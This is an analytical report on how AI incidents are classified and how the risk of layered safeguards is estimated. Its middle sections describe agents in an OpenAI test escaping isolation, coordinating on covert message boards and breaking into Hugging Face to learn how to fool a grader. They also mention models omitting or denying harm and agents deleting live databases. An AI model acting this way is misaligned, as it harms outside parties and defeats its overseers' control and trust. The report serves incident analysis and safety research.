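To see how much of this agreement a rule can produce, imagine 100 incidents that each have two causes. In half of them, someone gives an agent a vague instruction and it deletes the wrong database. In the other half, someone gives an agent too much access and it obeys a malicious web page. Two coders understand every incident perfectly but can record only one cause for each. Kappa is (*p* − *e*) / (1 − *e*), where *p* is the share of incidents they agree on and *e* is the share they would agree on by chance.

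| How the coders choose | Labels they record | Agreement | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|
| The cause closest to the harm | Wrong database; malicious page | 100% | 1 |
| The earliest cause | Vague instruction; too much access | 100% | 1 |
| Each coder tosses a coin | All four | 50% | 0.33 |

Both rules produce perfect agreement, but the resulting statistical summaries have no cause in common. A reader of the first would invest in defences against malicious pages, while a reader of the second would restrict access. The coders who toss coins look unreliable, although they know just as much about the incidents. A high kappa shows that coders applied the same instructions in the same way, but not that each incident had only one cause, because the instructions already limited them to one cause per incident.

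Under another of ROGUE-AI's rules, coders may choose "unchecked authority" only when no other cause applies. The label means that an agent took a drastic step without the confirmation or limit that a human process would require. It still accounts for 21 of the 72 incidents that harmed people outside a test or demonstration, just behind "wrong target" with 23. A missing confirmation step may also have contributed to many of the 23 deletions and payments that went to the wrong target. The rule excludes these from the 21, so better checks could probably have prevented more than 21 incidents.

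The researchers then tested the causes by rebuilding 96 of the incidents as 108 simulations with invented data. Nearly all the simulations have at least one control version, designed to remove the hazard given as the cause in the incident report while keeping the task. If a language model causes harm more often with the hazard than without it, that is evidence for the report's explanation.

One simulation is based on a July 2025 incident in which a coding agent from the company Replit deleted a customer's live database while it was supposed to change nothing. According to the report, this happened because development work and the live site shared a database. In the simulation, running the tests to check a small repair wipes the live records. Current models wiped the records in about half of their sessions, but in none of the 15 sessions where the tests used a temporary database.

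This comparison is like removing one change from the released agent in the leak example. It shows that the shared database mattered given everything else in the simulation, but not that it was the only thing that mattered. Taking away the agent's password for the live database would presumably also have prevented the deletion. An investigator who had started with the password would have found the same kind of evidence and might have named a different root cause.

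The researchers checked whether 208 sessions that ended in harm had more than one cause. They returned to the first harmful step in each session and had the same model choose again five times. They then repeated this with one thing changed, such as adding a warning or removing time pressure. In 118 sessions, at least one change substantially reduced the harm, and in 62 of those, two or more changes each did so separately. More than half of the sessions with an identified cause therefore had more than one, although the labelling scheme allows only one per incident.

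Those 62 are probably an undercount. A change qualified only if it at least halved the rate of harm and the statistical ranges for the two rates did not overlap. With five attempts with the change and five without, the ranges overlap unless harm falls from five out of five to zero, so any weaker effect would be missed. Testing one change at a time also misses cases in which either of two causes was enough to produce the harm. In 42 sessions, the model went on causing harm in at least four of five attempts and no single change qualified. Wang, Alam and colleagues describe these as cases in which the agent saw the hazard and acted anyway. Some of them might instead have had two sufficient causes, which the researchers could test by making two changes at once.

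These sessions are simulations with current models, not the original agents, and they can be wrong about what happened. The researchers could not reproduce 12 of the 108, including a version of the deletion by Amazon's agent Kiro, mostly because the reports include too little about what came before the harmful step. Asking the agent cannot replace a log, since one of the models omitted or denied the harm in its final message in 77 of 136 harmful sessions.

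The results also suggest investigating the setting before the model. Differences between the simulations explain 75% of the variation in how often harm occurred, and differences between the five models explain only 2%. Different models tended to behave alike in the same setting, but the same model could be harmless in one setting and destructive in another. This is a reason to doubt reports that attribute an incident to a particular model without describing its tools, access and task. The 2% applies only to the five models, which were all fairly capable. Much weaker models reproduced some incidents that none of the five reproduced.

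### What European rules require

The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, a voluntary code published in July 2025, is one of the few official documents that describe what an investigation of an AI incident should contain. Its safety and security chapter applies to companies with the most capable general-purpose models. After a serious incident, these companies should report the chain of events that directly or indirectly led to it and provide a root-cause analysis. The analysis describes which of the model's outputs contributed to the incident and why the model produced them, including the inputs it received and any safeguards that failed or were bypassed.

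This root-cause analysis can list several factors, and the words "directly or indirectly" allow for long causal chains, but it still starts from the output of one company's model. That works well when a model gives dangerous instructions because a safeguard failed, but less well when the output was unremarkable and the harm came from how another company's system used it. The first company could describe the other system as part of the chain of events, but it may have no access to that system's logs.

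The AI Act defines a serious incident as an incident or malfunction of "an AI system" that directly or indirectly leads to certain harms, including death, serious damage to health or property, and serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure. Under Article 73, the provider of a high-risk AI system must report a serious incident to the national authorities once it has established a causal link between the system and the incident, or a reasonable likelihood of one. The provider must then investigate.

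These rules can cover a harm that involves several providers' systems, because an indirect link is enough and the system need not have malfunctioned. But each provider has to decide separately whether its own high-risk system was involved, and Article 73 does not require the providers to investigate together or submit a joint account. Systems that the Act does not class as high-risk fall outside this duty even if they contributed as much. If one company's agent harms another company through a third company's software, as can happen when agents break out of a test, the authorities may receive several partial accounts or only one.

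The Act also doesn't specify which test establishes a causal link. If two providers' systems caused a harm only in combination, each system passes the but-for test and both providers should report. If either system alone would have been enough to cause the harm, each provider could use the but-for test to conclude that the harm would have happened anyway and that it has nothing to report. An authority could prevent this by asking providers to report whenever their system contributed to a set of conditions that was sufficient for the harm, and by comparing the providers' logs itself.

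## The Hugging Face breach of July 2026 under four taxonomies

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. The breach is unusually well documented because both companies and a team of outside researchers published accounts of it. It involved two models, hundreds of agents, a shared software service, a monitoring tool and the people who answered its alerts, so it is a good test of taxonomies that give each incident only one label.

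### From the first signs to the breach

The agents were working on ExploitGym, a benchmark that measures whether a model can find and exploit software weaknesses. According to OpenAI's technical report of 26 August, the company had switched off some safeguards to measure the models' full abilities. It ran the agents in an environment that was supposed to keep them off the internet, but they could install software through a package service inside OpenAI's research network.

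In May, during training, agents whose tasks depended on files they couldn't reach started using that service to leave notes for one another, and by 26 May some had used it to get onto the internet. On 27 June a monitoring tool raised an alert about an ExploitGym run. Responders found that agents were using the service as an improvised message board, but the on-call staff advised that there was no need to stop the run. On 4 July the agents' activity overloaded the service, and OpenAI then discovered that they had gained administrator control of it. OpenAI replaced the service with a fresh copy, closed the weaknesses it had found, and resumed its cyber evaluations on 7 July.

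By 8 July agents had reached the internet again and set up new message boards. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes what followed. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, investigated with a researcher from Redwood Research, another nonprofit. OpenAI had launched at least tens of thousands of agents, supposedly isolated from one another. By 13 July about 1,200 of them had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on the main board, and about 700 had joined an attack on Hugging Face. Of the 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours before the attack began, over 90% took part. Between 11 and 13 July the attacking agents gained control of some of Hugging Face's servers and copied credentials, private data and code.

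Drawing on a log of more than 17,000 events, Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reported on 16 July an intrusion by an autonomous system of AI agents. Hugging Face did not know which model the agents used. OpenAI contacted Hugging Face the next day, but only as a customer worried about its own data. On 19 July, OpenAI's monitoring tool raised an alert about activity inside OpenAI's own systems, and on 20 July its investigators found Hugging Face credentials among the agents' files. Hugging Face had already replaced two of those credentials after the attack. OpenAI announced on 21 July that its models were involved.

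### What the agents were after

Many of the agents had tasks that were impossible to solve in the intended way. They soon found another way to work out the answers, but they believed that an automated scorer would read the record of their actions and reject improperly obtained answers. METR concludes that they attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked, so that they could deceive it. As far as METR could tell, OpenAI was not running this check, and the agents could have received full marks by submitting the answers they already had.

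OpenAI's report instead describes agents that "looked to cheat by finding the solutions online". Fortune (2026) gave a similar explanation in July. METR's evidence comes partly from 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour. An AI model classified their reasoning and found that 97 were interested in the scorer and 89 in solutions or other agents' records. It classified the scorer as the main motive for about 60% and solutions or records for about 30%. Most agents therefore had both motives, so the two accounts overlap. METR did not have time to check these classifications in detail.

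The difference still matters for prevention. If the agents were mainly looking for solutions, OpenAI could give them less reason to search by keeping solutions off the internet. But an agent that already has an answer would still have a reason to search for how it will be graded.

METR's investigators spent six days at OpenAI and had about 1,300 records of agents' actions and reasoning, many of them millions of tokens long. They had to rely on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models that had taken part in the attack, to read much of this material. They say it made errors and often adopted the point of view of the agents it was reading about, and they could not rule out deliberate deception. The counts of agents and messages are more reliable than the findings about motive, because the investigators could trace most messages to the agents that wrote them.

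### Which conditions made the breach possible

The agents departed from their instructions, which were to use one specified weakness in one target program. Many wrote in their reasoning that Hugging Face was out of bounds, and at least one recognised the attack as malicious and did not take part. OpenAI traces the behaviour partly to training, which had rewarded agents for cheating and for probing their surroundings. Cheating and probing both became more common as training went on.

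If every agent had followed its instructions, there would have been no attack. Correcting one agent would probably have changed little, because others had set up a separate message board five hours before the main one, and agents found more than one way into Hugging Face's systems. It is harder to say whether correcting one model would have prevented the attack. About 95% of the agents involved ran on an internal research model that OpenAI had trained to be persistent and to collaborate. The rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, and one of these repeated a break-in that another agent had developed. Neither report establishes whether the Sol agents would have attacked without the other model's discoveries.

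OpenAI also tested the agents with the standing instructions and surrounding software that its coding product uses. In preliminary experiments, their tendency to break into systems outside the task fell to less than 1% of its previous level. If the number of attackers fell to 1%, 700 would become seven. Seven agents might never have built up a busy message board, or one of them might have made the discovery that drew in others. The experiments suggest that this setup greatly reduces the risk, but they don't show that it would have prevented the breach.

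Isolation failed in two ways. OpenAI wanted to keep the agents off the internet, but the package service departed from its specification because previously unknown flaws let them reach it. OpenAI also wanted to keep the agents separate from one another. METR believes the service was never designed to hide one user's activity from another, so in this respect it worked normally. Like the software on the Mars Polar Lander, the service could meet its specification while violating a requirement for the whole system.

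Complete isolation from the internet would have prevented the attack, because the agents could not have reached Hugging Face. OpenAI brought a rebuilt but only partly repaired service online early on 6 July, and agents were back on the internet about two days later. It is less certain that keeping the agents apart would have prevented the attack. METR believes that together they reached several milestones that even long-running agents of similar ability would probably not have reached alone. But one agent found both working Hugging Face credentials and, a day later, the first way into the company's systems. It had apparently looked for credentials because of a request on the board, so its contribution may also have depended on the others.

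On 27 June the monitoring tool worked and the responders correctly identified what was happening. The weak point was the decision to let the run continue. OpenAI does not say whether that decision broke any rule, and before the breach it had not begun to define which kinds of agent behaviour staff must escalate. It also says that in early July the leaders responsible for incident response did not appreciate the significance of the message board. The staff may therefore have followed their procedures, in which case the procedures were inadequate.

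OpenAI claims that its current monitoring system, which reads models' written reasoning, would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. But OpenAI tested this claim itself, already knowing what the agents had done, and METR's investigation did not cover safeguards. The alert also could have prevented the breach only if someone had acted on it, which nobody did in June. A better monitor together with a rule to stop the run could plausibly have prevented the breach, but the evidence that the monitor alone would have been enough is weaker.

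The design of the evaluation gave the agents a reason to look for other routes. ExploitGym has 898 tasks, including 198 (22%) that no OpenAI model has ever solved. Those 198 make up 93% of the tasks discussed on the message board, so an unsolved task was about 47 times as likely as any other to come up there. Agents also became more likely to join the board the longer OpenAI let them work. The long working times and missing safeguards were deliberate, but the impossible tasks were an oversight by the benchmark's creators, who estimate that 30% to 40% of the targets cannot be exploited as intended.

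These figures are strong evidence that impossible tasks contributed to the breach. Neither report describes a rerun with only solvable tasks, so the figures do not show that removing the impossible ones would have prevented it. The agents' mistaken belief about the scorer may have been just as necessary. If OpenAI had told them that nobody would check how they got their answers, most would have had little reason to attack Hugging Face. That would have been a bad fix, because it would have prevented the breach by making it easier to cheat.

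The breach also relied on two flaws in how Hugging Face's servers processed datasets, which the company found and fixed. Without these flaws, the agents could not have used the routes they did, but they might have found others, since they had days to work and had already got around one set of repairs at OpenAI.

The Decoder reports that METR wants independent investigators to establish whether particular training runs reinforced this kind of behaviour and whether a developer's countermeasures address the causes. METR's investigation of the breach covered neither question, and the evidence about training comes only from OpenAI. Early on 12 July, a large share of the agents, including all the main coordinators of the attack, stopped running at about the same time. METR doesn't know why, so it is unclear how much further the attack might have gone.

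### One breach, four classifications

Commentators quickly chose a single explanation for the breach. IANS's *OpenAI's Postmortem Recasts the Hugging Face Breach as an Incident Response Failure* (2026) focuses on incident response, while Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) stresses the signs that OpenAI missed or did not act on. OpenAI attributes the agents' behaviour to a rare combination of impossible tasks, persistent models and messages between agents. The table shows how an analyst might classify the breach under the four taxonomies.

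| Taxonomy | Best-fitting label | What the label leaves out | Remedy it suggests |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepMind's four risk areas | Misalignment | The impossible tasks and the decision on 27 June | Better training, backed by monitoring and access controls |
| CSET's six mechanisms | AI failure, and failure of human oversight | The agents' influence on one another | More dependable models and clearer duties for the people overseeing them |
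| MIT causal taxonomy | Caused by AI, intentional, before deployment | OpenAI's decisions and the flaws at both companies | Tighter control of models during testing |
| MAST | System design: an agent disobeys its task specification | The harm to Hugging Face and everything people did | Clearer tasks and roles for agents |

DeepMind's misalignment label fits because the agents' own reasoning is good evidence that they knew they were going beyond their task. The main alternative is structural risk, which applies only if no single change would have prevented the harm. If each agent counts as a separate system, the breach probably qualifies, because changing one agent would have left hundreds of others to carry on. If the research model or OpenAI's whole testing environment counts as one system, the breach probably doesn't qualify. The analyst has to decide what counts as a system, because the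 definition doesn't specify it, and the two answers point to different remedies.

CSET's scheme allows several mechanisms for one incident, so it can record both the agents' behaviour and the decision to let the June run continue, but it has no label for interactions between the agents. A strict coder might also exclude the breach, because the scheme tracks harm from an AI system's deployment and OpenAI never intended to release the research model.

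How a coder fills in the MIT taxonomy's intent variable depends on whose account they use. The agents broke into Hugging Face on purpose, but OpenAI calls the models' actions "unintended", and coders have to follow their source. Two coders, one using METR's report and the other OpenAI's, could both follow the instructions and give opposite answers. The timing is also mixed, because GPT-5.6 Sol is a public product but these copies were running in a test.

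MAST fits worst because its designers studied agents that were supposed to work as a team. METR did find breakdowns in teamwork on the message board, including agents that overwrote one another's work. MAST could classify those, but correcting them would have made the attack more efficient. The harm came from cooperation that nobody wanted, and MAST has no category for that because it treats cooperation as the goal.

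### The changes OpenAI made

OpenAI's plan has four parts: containment, monitoring, alignment and incident response. The company is cutting its research systems' access to the internet and putting separate layers of network controls around high-risk work. It has removed the package service from the environment where the agents ran. It now also monitors models' reasoning during training and evaluation. Staff must now pause any activity that triggers a severe alert unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is a false alarm. In training, OpenAI plans to discourage cheating more consistently and to make agents more resistant to messages from unverified channels. A new protocol will specify who can stop a run.

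No single label leads to all of this. DeepMind's comes closest, because Shah and colleagues recommend monitoring and access controls in case training fails to prevent misalignment. It offers little guidance on who should answer an alert, but CSET's human oversight label covers that. The work on messages between agents follows most naturally from "multi-agent risks", a category in the MIT repository's domain taxonomy but not in its causal taxonomy.

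None of the four labels points to the impossible tasks, and the plan includes no step for screening them out of evaluations, although OpenAI did stop running ExploitGym. There may be a practical reason for this, since METR notes that it is not always easy to tell whether a weakness can be exploited, and OpenAI writes that it cannot ensure that every training problem has an intended solution. If some impossible tasks will always get through, agents have to behave acceptably when they encounter one. Still, removing the 198 tasks that no model has solved would take little effort and, judging by the message board figures, would probably help.

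### Anthropic's breaches and the misconfigured environment

On 30 July, Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) disclosed that Claude models had gained unauthorised access to the real systems of three organisations. The models had reached the internet from a test environment belonging to an outside company, which Help Net Security's *Anthropic’s Claude breached three companies during security tests* (2026) identifies as Irregular. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), published a month later, blames a misconfiguration in that environment.

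This looks much more like an isolated failure. The environment had internet access when it was supposed to have none, and the correct setting would have prevented all three breaches. OECD's *Anthropic AI Models Breach Security During Testing, Prompting Safety Overhaul* (2026), an AI-generated entry in an incident monitor, treats the misconfiguration as the direct cause.

An isolated failure also requires the other components to have behaved as expected, and the case that they did is stronger for the Claude models than for OpenAI's agents. *Anthropic says Claude models accessed real systems in tests* (Tarre, 2026) reports that each model was doing a capture-the-flag exercise, in which the player breaks into a system to retrieve a hidden piece of data. The instructions described the setting as simulated, with no internet access. If a model attacked a real company because it had been told the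 setting was simulated, it was doing what it had been asked to do, on false information. This explanation does not apply to the attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents.

On 4 August the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, reported that Claude Mythos 5 had taken unauthorised actions on the live internet during one of the institute's tests. The institute had given the model internet access on purpose, so a wrong setting cannot explain the incident. This test doesn't show what the models believed in the earlier three, but it weakens the assumption that a correctly configured environment is all Anthropic needs.

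The other reason is that whatever monitoring was in place did not bring the breaches to light before Anthropic reviewed its records. According to the OECD entry, the breaches took place between April and July, and Anthropic found them by reviewing 141,006 runs, six of which were involved. The entry also mentions a temporary halt in training, stronger security protocols and organisational changes, which go well beyond correcting a setting. This may simply be caution, but it suggests that Anthropic did not consider the misconfiguration a complete explanation.

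The six runs alone cannot establish whether the failure was isolated. Claude could have obtained internet access in 141,006 runs, but one cannot tell from that total how many had the faulty setting, or in how many a model noticed that its target was real and stopped. Anthropic could learn more by repeating the six exercises against harmless copies of the three organisations' systems, once with the original instructions and once with a warning that the internet connection was real. If the models attacked only under the original instructions, the case for an isolated failure would be much stronger.

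## Estimating risk when failures are not independent

A company deciding whether to release an AI product has to estimate how likely a harm is, often from separate tests of each safeguard. The simplest method is to multiply the safeguards' failure rates, but if the safeguards tend to fail together, the true risk can be a thousand times higher than this estimate.

### From component failures to the chance of an accident

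Fault trees are a more careful method. Ruijters and Stoelinga's *Fault Tree Analysis* traces them to Bell Labs in the 1960s, where engineers used them to analyse a ballistic missile. The analyst starts with the accident, called the top event, and works down to basic events, which are usually failures of single components. Gates connect the levels. The output of an AND gate occurs only if all its inputs occur, that of an OR gate if at least one does, and that of a voting gate if a minimum number do, such as two out of three.

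Two events are independent if the occurrence of one does not change the probability of the other. If independent events have probabilities *p*₁ and *p*₂, both occur with probability *p*₁*p*₂. At least one occurs with probability 1 − (1 − *p*₁)(1 − *p*₂), which is close to *p*₁ + *p*₂ when *p*₁ and *p*₂ are small.

Ruijters and Stoelinga use the example of a computer with one bus (the link between its parts), one power supply, two processors and three memory units. It can run with one processor and two memory units. The analyst looks for the minimal cut sets, which are the smallest combinations of failures that bring the computer down. With some invented failure probabilities, they are:

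| Minimal cut set | Probability |
|---|---|
| The bus | 0.0001 |
| The power supply | 0.001 |
| Both processors | 0.01 × 0.01 = 0.0001 |
| Any two of the three memory units | 3 × 0.001² = 0.000003 |

The sum is about 0.0012, or 1 in 830. It double-counts cases where two cut sets occur at once, but the error is negligible with probabilities this small.

Fault trees therefore handle combinations of failures well, whereas FMEA mostly considers failures one at a time. Fault trees can also handle shared parts. Both processors need the same power supply, so the analyst enters it as a single event in both branches of the tree. An analyst who instead calculated a failure rate for each processor with its power and memory, then multiplied the two rates, would estimate the computer's risk at about 0.0002, less than a fifth of the correct figure.

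### When every part works

If a fault tree's basic events are all component failures, it cannot represent a harm that occurs while every component works. The structure function, *φ*(*x*₁, …, *x*ₙ), shows why. Each *x* is 1 if that component works and 0 if it has failed, and *φ* is 1 if the whole system works and 0 if it doesn't. For a system that needs only one of its two processors, *φ* = 1 − (1 − *x*₁)(1 − *x*₂), which equals 1 when both processors work.

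The standard model assumes that the system works when all its components work, so *φ*(1, …, 1) = 1, and that a further failure never repairs a broken system. Ruijters and Stoelinga define the same relationship using the set of failed events. If that set is empty, no gate has an input that could switch it on, so the top event cannot occur.

In the double refund, the shop lost money even though the filter and the payment tool both worked. A correct structure function would need *φ*(1, 1) = 0, which the standard model rules out. A fault tree built from failures of the filter and the tool would give the wrong probability even if the analyst knew both failure rates exactly.

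The Mars Polar Lander violates both assumptions. Suppose that only one leg sensor gave a false signal long enough to count as a touchdown. In that case, the lander crashed with every component working, and it would have been saved if that sensor had been stuck on or stuck off, because the software could cope with either fault. Analysts can represent such cases by adding NOT gates. Ruijters and Stoelinga note that a tree in which a failure repairs the system often indicates a modelling error, but such a tree would have described the lander accurately.

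An analyst can also include basic events in a fault tree that are not failures, such as "the customer asks for a refund twice" and "nothing checks for earlier refunds". If 1 customer in 200 asks twice and the check is certainly missing, the tree correctly gives a risk of 1 in 200 per customer. But the analyst can include the missing check only if somebody has noticed that it is missing.

### One cause behind three safeguards

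Suppose an AI product has three safeguards against leaking private data: a model trained to refuse, a filter on its answers, and a monitor that can block a conversation. Each misses 1 harmful request in 100, and a leak occurs only if all three miss the same request. If the misses are independent, the probability that a harmful request causes a leak is 0.01³, or 1 in a million.

They may not be independent. If all three use the same language model, for example, a piece of slang that it misunderstands could get past them all. Engineers often estimate the effect of such common-cause failures with the beta-factor model, in which *β* is the share of each component's failures that come from a cause affecting every component at once. If *β* is one tenth:

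- The shared cause defeats all three safeguards with probability 0.1 × 0.01 = 0.001.
- Each safeguard fails for its own reasons with probability 0.9 × 0.01 = 0.009.
- All three fail for their own reasons with probability 0.009³, or about 0.0000007.
- The total is about 0.001, or 1 in 1,000.

The risk is a thousand times higher than the independent estimate, although each safeguard is as reliable as before. In a fault tree, the shared cause would be one input to an OR gate, and the other input would be an AND gate joining the three separate failures. The next table shows how often all three safeguards fail together for different values of *β*, when each still misses 1 request in 100.

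| Share of failures with a common cause (*β*) | Two safeguards | Three safeguards | Ten safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 1 million | 1 in 10²⁰ |
| 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 9,100 | 1 in 91,000 | 1 in 100,000 |
| 1 in 100 | 1 in 5,050 | 1 in 9,900 | 1 in 10,000 |
| 1 in 10 | 1 in 925 | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 1,000 |
| All | 1 in 100 | 1 in 100 | 1 in 100 |

When *β* is one tenth, ten safeguards are barely better than two. A fourth safeguard that misses 1 request in 10 would help much more if the shared cause did not affect it, reducing the risk to about 1 in 10,000.

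A shared part can also undermine two safeguards in different ways, as OpenAI's package service did before the Hugging Face breach. The agents reached the internet through a failure in the service, but their message board relied on the service's normal functions, so an analyst who listed only its failures would have missed the board.

The beta-factor model is crude because it treats a shared cause as defeating either all the safeguards or none. A real shared cause might defeat two of them, or make every failure more likely. The model also needs a value for *β*. Engineers can estimate *β* for pumps or valves from years of maintenance records, but AI safeguards are too new and change too often to have comparable records. The closest evidence comes from experiments on programs and models that people hoped would fail independently.

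### Programs that different people wrote

In N-version programming, several people or teams write the same program separately, and a computer runs all the versions and takes the majority answer. The hope is that their mistakes will be independent. *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (Knight and Leveson, 1986) tested whether they are.

Students at two American universities wrote 27 programs from one specification. Each program had to read simulated radar data and decide whether to launch a missile interceptor. The researchers told the students not to discuss the task and accepted a program only after it passed 200 random tests. They then ran each program on a million random cases and compared its 241 results per case with those of another program that had already been through several million tests.

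The programs were very reliable. Six never failed, and the worst failed in fewer than 1% of cases. If failures were independent, these individual failure rates would imply about 127 cases in which two or more programs failed together, but there were 1,255. The same calculation predicts less than one case in which three or more failed together, and there were 704.

Many of the shared mistakes were subtle. Four programmers compared the cosines of two angles instead of the angles themselves, which is correct in exact mathematics but not at the task's limited precision. Others forgot one of the two ways in which three points can form a straight line. Programs from both universities had these kinds of faults, so contact between classmates is unlikely to explain them.

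Programs can fail together because some inputs are harder than others, even when neither programmer influenced the other and no shared part broke. Suppose that 1% of inputs are hard, and that each of two programs gets half of these wrong and never fails on the rest. Each program then fails on 0.5% of all inputs. Even if the two fail independently on the hard inputs, both fail on 0.25% of all inputs, which is 100 times the 0.0025% that an analyst would get by multiplying their overall rates.

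Knight and Leveson studied one small task, and most of their programmers had little professional experience. They warn that the result may not extend to other programs. They also do not reject N-version programming, since more versions might still provide the reliability a project needs. Their experiment is strong evidence against assuming independence without checking, but it doesn't provide a value of *β* for other systems.

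Checking whether failures are independent can take a very large number of tests. Butler and Finelli argue in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* that experiments cannot justify the assumption that failures are independent for extremely reliable software. For the three safeguards, testers would need about 3 million harmful requests without a joint failure to be 95% confident that the true rate of joint failure is below 1 in a million, but only about 3,000 to be equally confident that it is below 1 in 1,000. A company can therefore use relatively few requests to check for a shared cause as large as the one in the example, although the result applies only to the kinds of request it tests.

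### Language models that choose the same wrong answer

Language models have made it cheap to produce many versions of a program, and *Reliability via N-version programming?* (Shape of Code, 2026) reports that people have started experimenting with this. Developers also use one model to check another. Both practices work better if different models make different mistakes.

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) used models' answers to thousands of multiple-choice questions on two public leaderboards. For each pair of models, it counted how often the two chose the same wrong answer on questions that both got wrong.

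| Leaderboard | Models | Same wrong answer | Expected from random choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Helm | 71 | 60% | 33% |
| Hugging Face | 349 | 42% | 13% |

Models from the same company agreed more often, and so did more accurate models, even when they came from different companies. A model from Google and one from the company Writer gave the same answer on more than 99.8% of the questions both got wrong, although Kim and colleagues knew of no announced connection between them. A developer who buys a model from one company and a monitor from another may therefore get less independence than the different company names suggest.

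These percentages measure how often two models agree when both are wrong, not how often both are wrong, so they aren't values of *β*. Two models could agree on every shared error and still make a good pair of safeguards if they almost never failed on the same question. The researchers' test of models as judges is closer to how safeguards work. When one model graded others, it overrated the less accurate ones because it accepted wrong answers that it would have given itself.

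They also simulated a job market in which each firm used a randomly chosen model to rank the same applicants and interviewed the top quarter. With 20 firms, about 20% of applicants got no interview anywhere. If the firms had ranked people at random, the figure would have been 0.75²⁰, or about 0.3%. Some of the difference is harmless, because the firms were filling the same job and careful human recruiters would also agree that some applicants were unsuitable.

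Errors in test questions can exaggerate the agreement between models' mistakes. In *LLMs and the Madness of Crowds* (2024), all 37 models tested got the same 160 questions wrong. On seven of these, at least 36 models chose the same answer, but in six the official answer was wrong or more than one option was correct. Extreme agreement on an answer marked wrong may therefore be a sign of a faulty question rather than a shared mistake.

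*Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) measured the practical effect of shared errors. Models that failed a question chose the same wrong answer 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. If their errors were independent, 15 models that were each right only 70% of the time would reach about 95% by majority vote.

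At least one of the 15 models was right on 98.4% of the questions, and all 15 were wrong on the remaining 1.6%. If their errors had been independent and each model had been wrong half the time, all 15 would have been wrong on about 0.003%. For layered safeguards, the 98.4% figure is more relevant than the vote, since only one safeguard needs to catch a harmful request to stop it. The test covered legal questions, so it shows that models can share blind spots, but not how large those would be in a set of safety filters.

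### Whether alignment techniques share weaknesses

Developers who train AI systems to behave as people intend often speak of defence in depth, which means using several layers of protection in case one fails. In the "Swiss cheese" picture, each layer has holes, and an accident happens when the holes line up. *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (Dung and Mai, 2026) gives the example of ten techniques that each fail 1 time in 10. All ten fail together 1 time in 10 billion if their failures are independent, but 1 time in 10 if they are perfectly correlated.

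Dung and Mai consider seven techniques and seven conditions that might defeat them. The conditions include an AI system pretending during training to share its developers' goals, several systems colluding, and capabilities increasing suddenly. For each technique, they argue from the literature whether each condition would create a non-negligible chance of failure. They ran no experiments, and they call the analysis exploratory.

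Dung and Mai conclude that the techniques easiest to add to today's training methods share most of their weaknesses. Training on human ratings, training on AI ratings, and using a weaker model to supervise a stronger one are all vulnerable to the same five conditions. Six of the seven techniques are vulnerable to a model that learns to behave well in training and then behaves dangerously in new situations. They see more promise in combining debate, in which two AI systems argue before a human judge, with methods that detect and change a model's internal representations, because these two approaches have mostly different weaknesses.

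Some of Dung and Mai's classifications are inconsistent. Their summary table marks iterated amplification, in which a person breaks hard tasks into parts for AI systems to solve, as safe from deception and collusion, but their text warns about both. If the text is right, the technique has four weaknesses instead of two and does not belong among the least vulnerable, where their conclusion places it.

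Techniques can share a weakness and still rarely fail together. Suppose a condition occurs 10% of the time, and each of three techniques then fails with probability 0.1, independently of the others, and never fails otherwise. Each technique fails 1 time in 100 overall, and all three fail together 1 time in 10,000. If the condition instead occurred 1% of the time and always defeated all three, each would still fail 1 time in 100, but all three would also fail together 1 time in 100. Dung and Mai's table would look the same in both cases, so it is useful for deciding which combinations to test but not for calculating risk.

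### From hazards to estimates in probabilistic risk assessment

Probabilistic risk assessment estimates how likely accidents are and how much harm they would do, usually by breaking them into chains of events. The nuclear and aerospace industries have used it for decades. Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues (2025), in *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI*, designed a version for general-purpose AI systems, with a workbook that takes assessors from hazards to estimates:

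1. Choose an aspect of the system from a prepared list, such as a capability, an area of knowledge, a kind of access, or a part of society that might suffer.
2. Imagine that aspect at its highest plausible level, with the others unchanged, and ask what harm becomes possible.
3. Write out the steps from the AI system to the harm.
4. Rate the harm's severity on a six-level scale and its likelihood in one of nine bands, from about 1 in 10 or more to less than 1 in a trillion.
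5. Look up the resulting risk level, from 0 to 9, in a table.

The method's scenarios don't have to start with a failure, which addresses the main limitation of a component fault tree. Wisakanto and colleagues ask assessors to consider harm from AI systems that succeed at something people don't want, as well as from those that fail at something people do want.

Assessors can estimate the likelihood of harm by multiplying the probabilities of the steps that lead to it. If an AI system has a dangerous capability with probability 0.5, someone misuses it with probability 0.1, and the misuse causes harm with probability 0.02, the likelihood of harm is 0.001. The steps don't have to be independent, as long as each probability is conditional on the earlier steps having occurred.

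In the example with three safeguards and a shared cause, the second safeguard misses 1% of all harmful requests, but about 11% of those that get past the first. The third misses about 93% of those that get past both. Multiplying 0.01, 0.11 and 0.93 correctly shows that about 1 in 1,000 harmful requests gets past all three. An assessor who tests each safeguard separately would use 0.01 for all three and get 1 in a million.

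The workbook has an optional matrix in which assessors consider how pairs of aspects interact. If a pair creates a new danger or increases an existing one, they write a separate scenario with its own estimates. There are too many larger combinations to check one by one, so they consider only those that come from known or imagined threats. The aspects mostly describe one AI system and its uses, so assessors could still miss an interaction between two companies' products. Wisakanto and colleagues list modelling correlated failures across several AI systems as future research.

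The final summary gives the highest risk level in each group of scenarios, so that minor risks don't dilute a serious one. But this can hide the combined risk of many unlikely scenarios. If 100 independent scenarios each have a 1 in 1,000 chance of causing similar harm, the chance that at least one does is about 9.5%, although the highest individual figure is 0.1%. To notice this, readers need the separate table that counts the scenarios at each level of severity and likelihood.

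### Where the numbers come from

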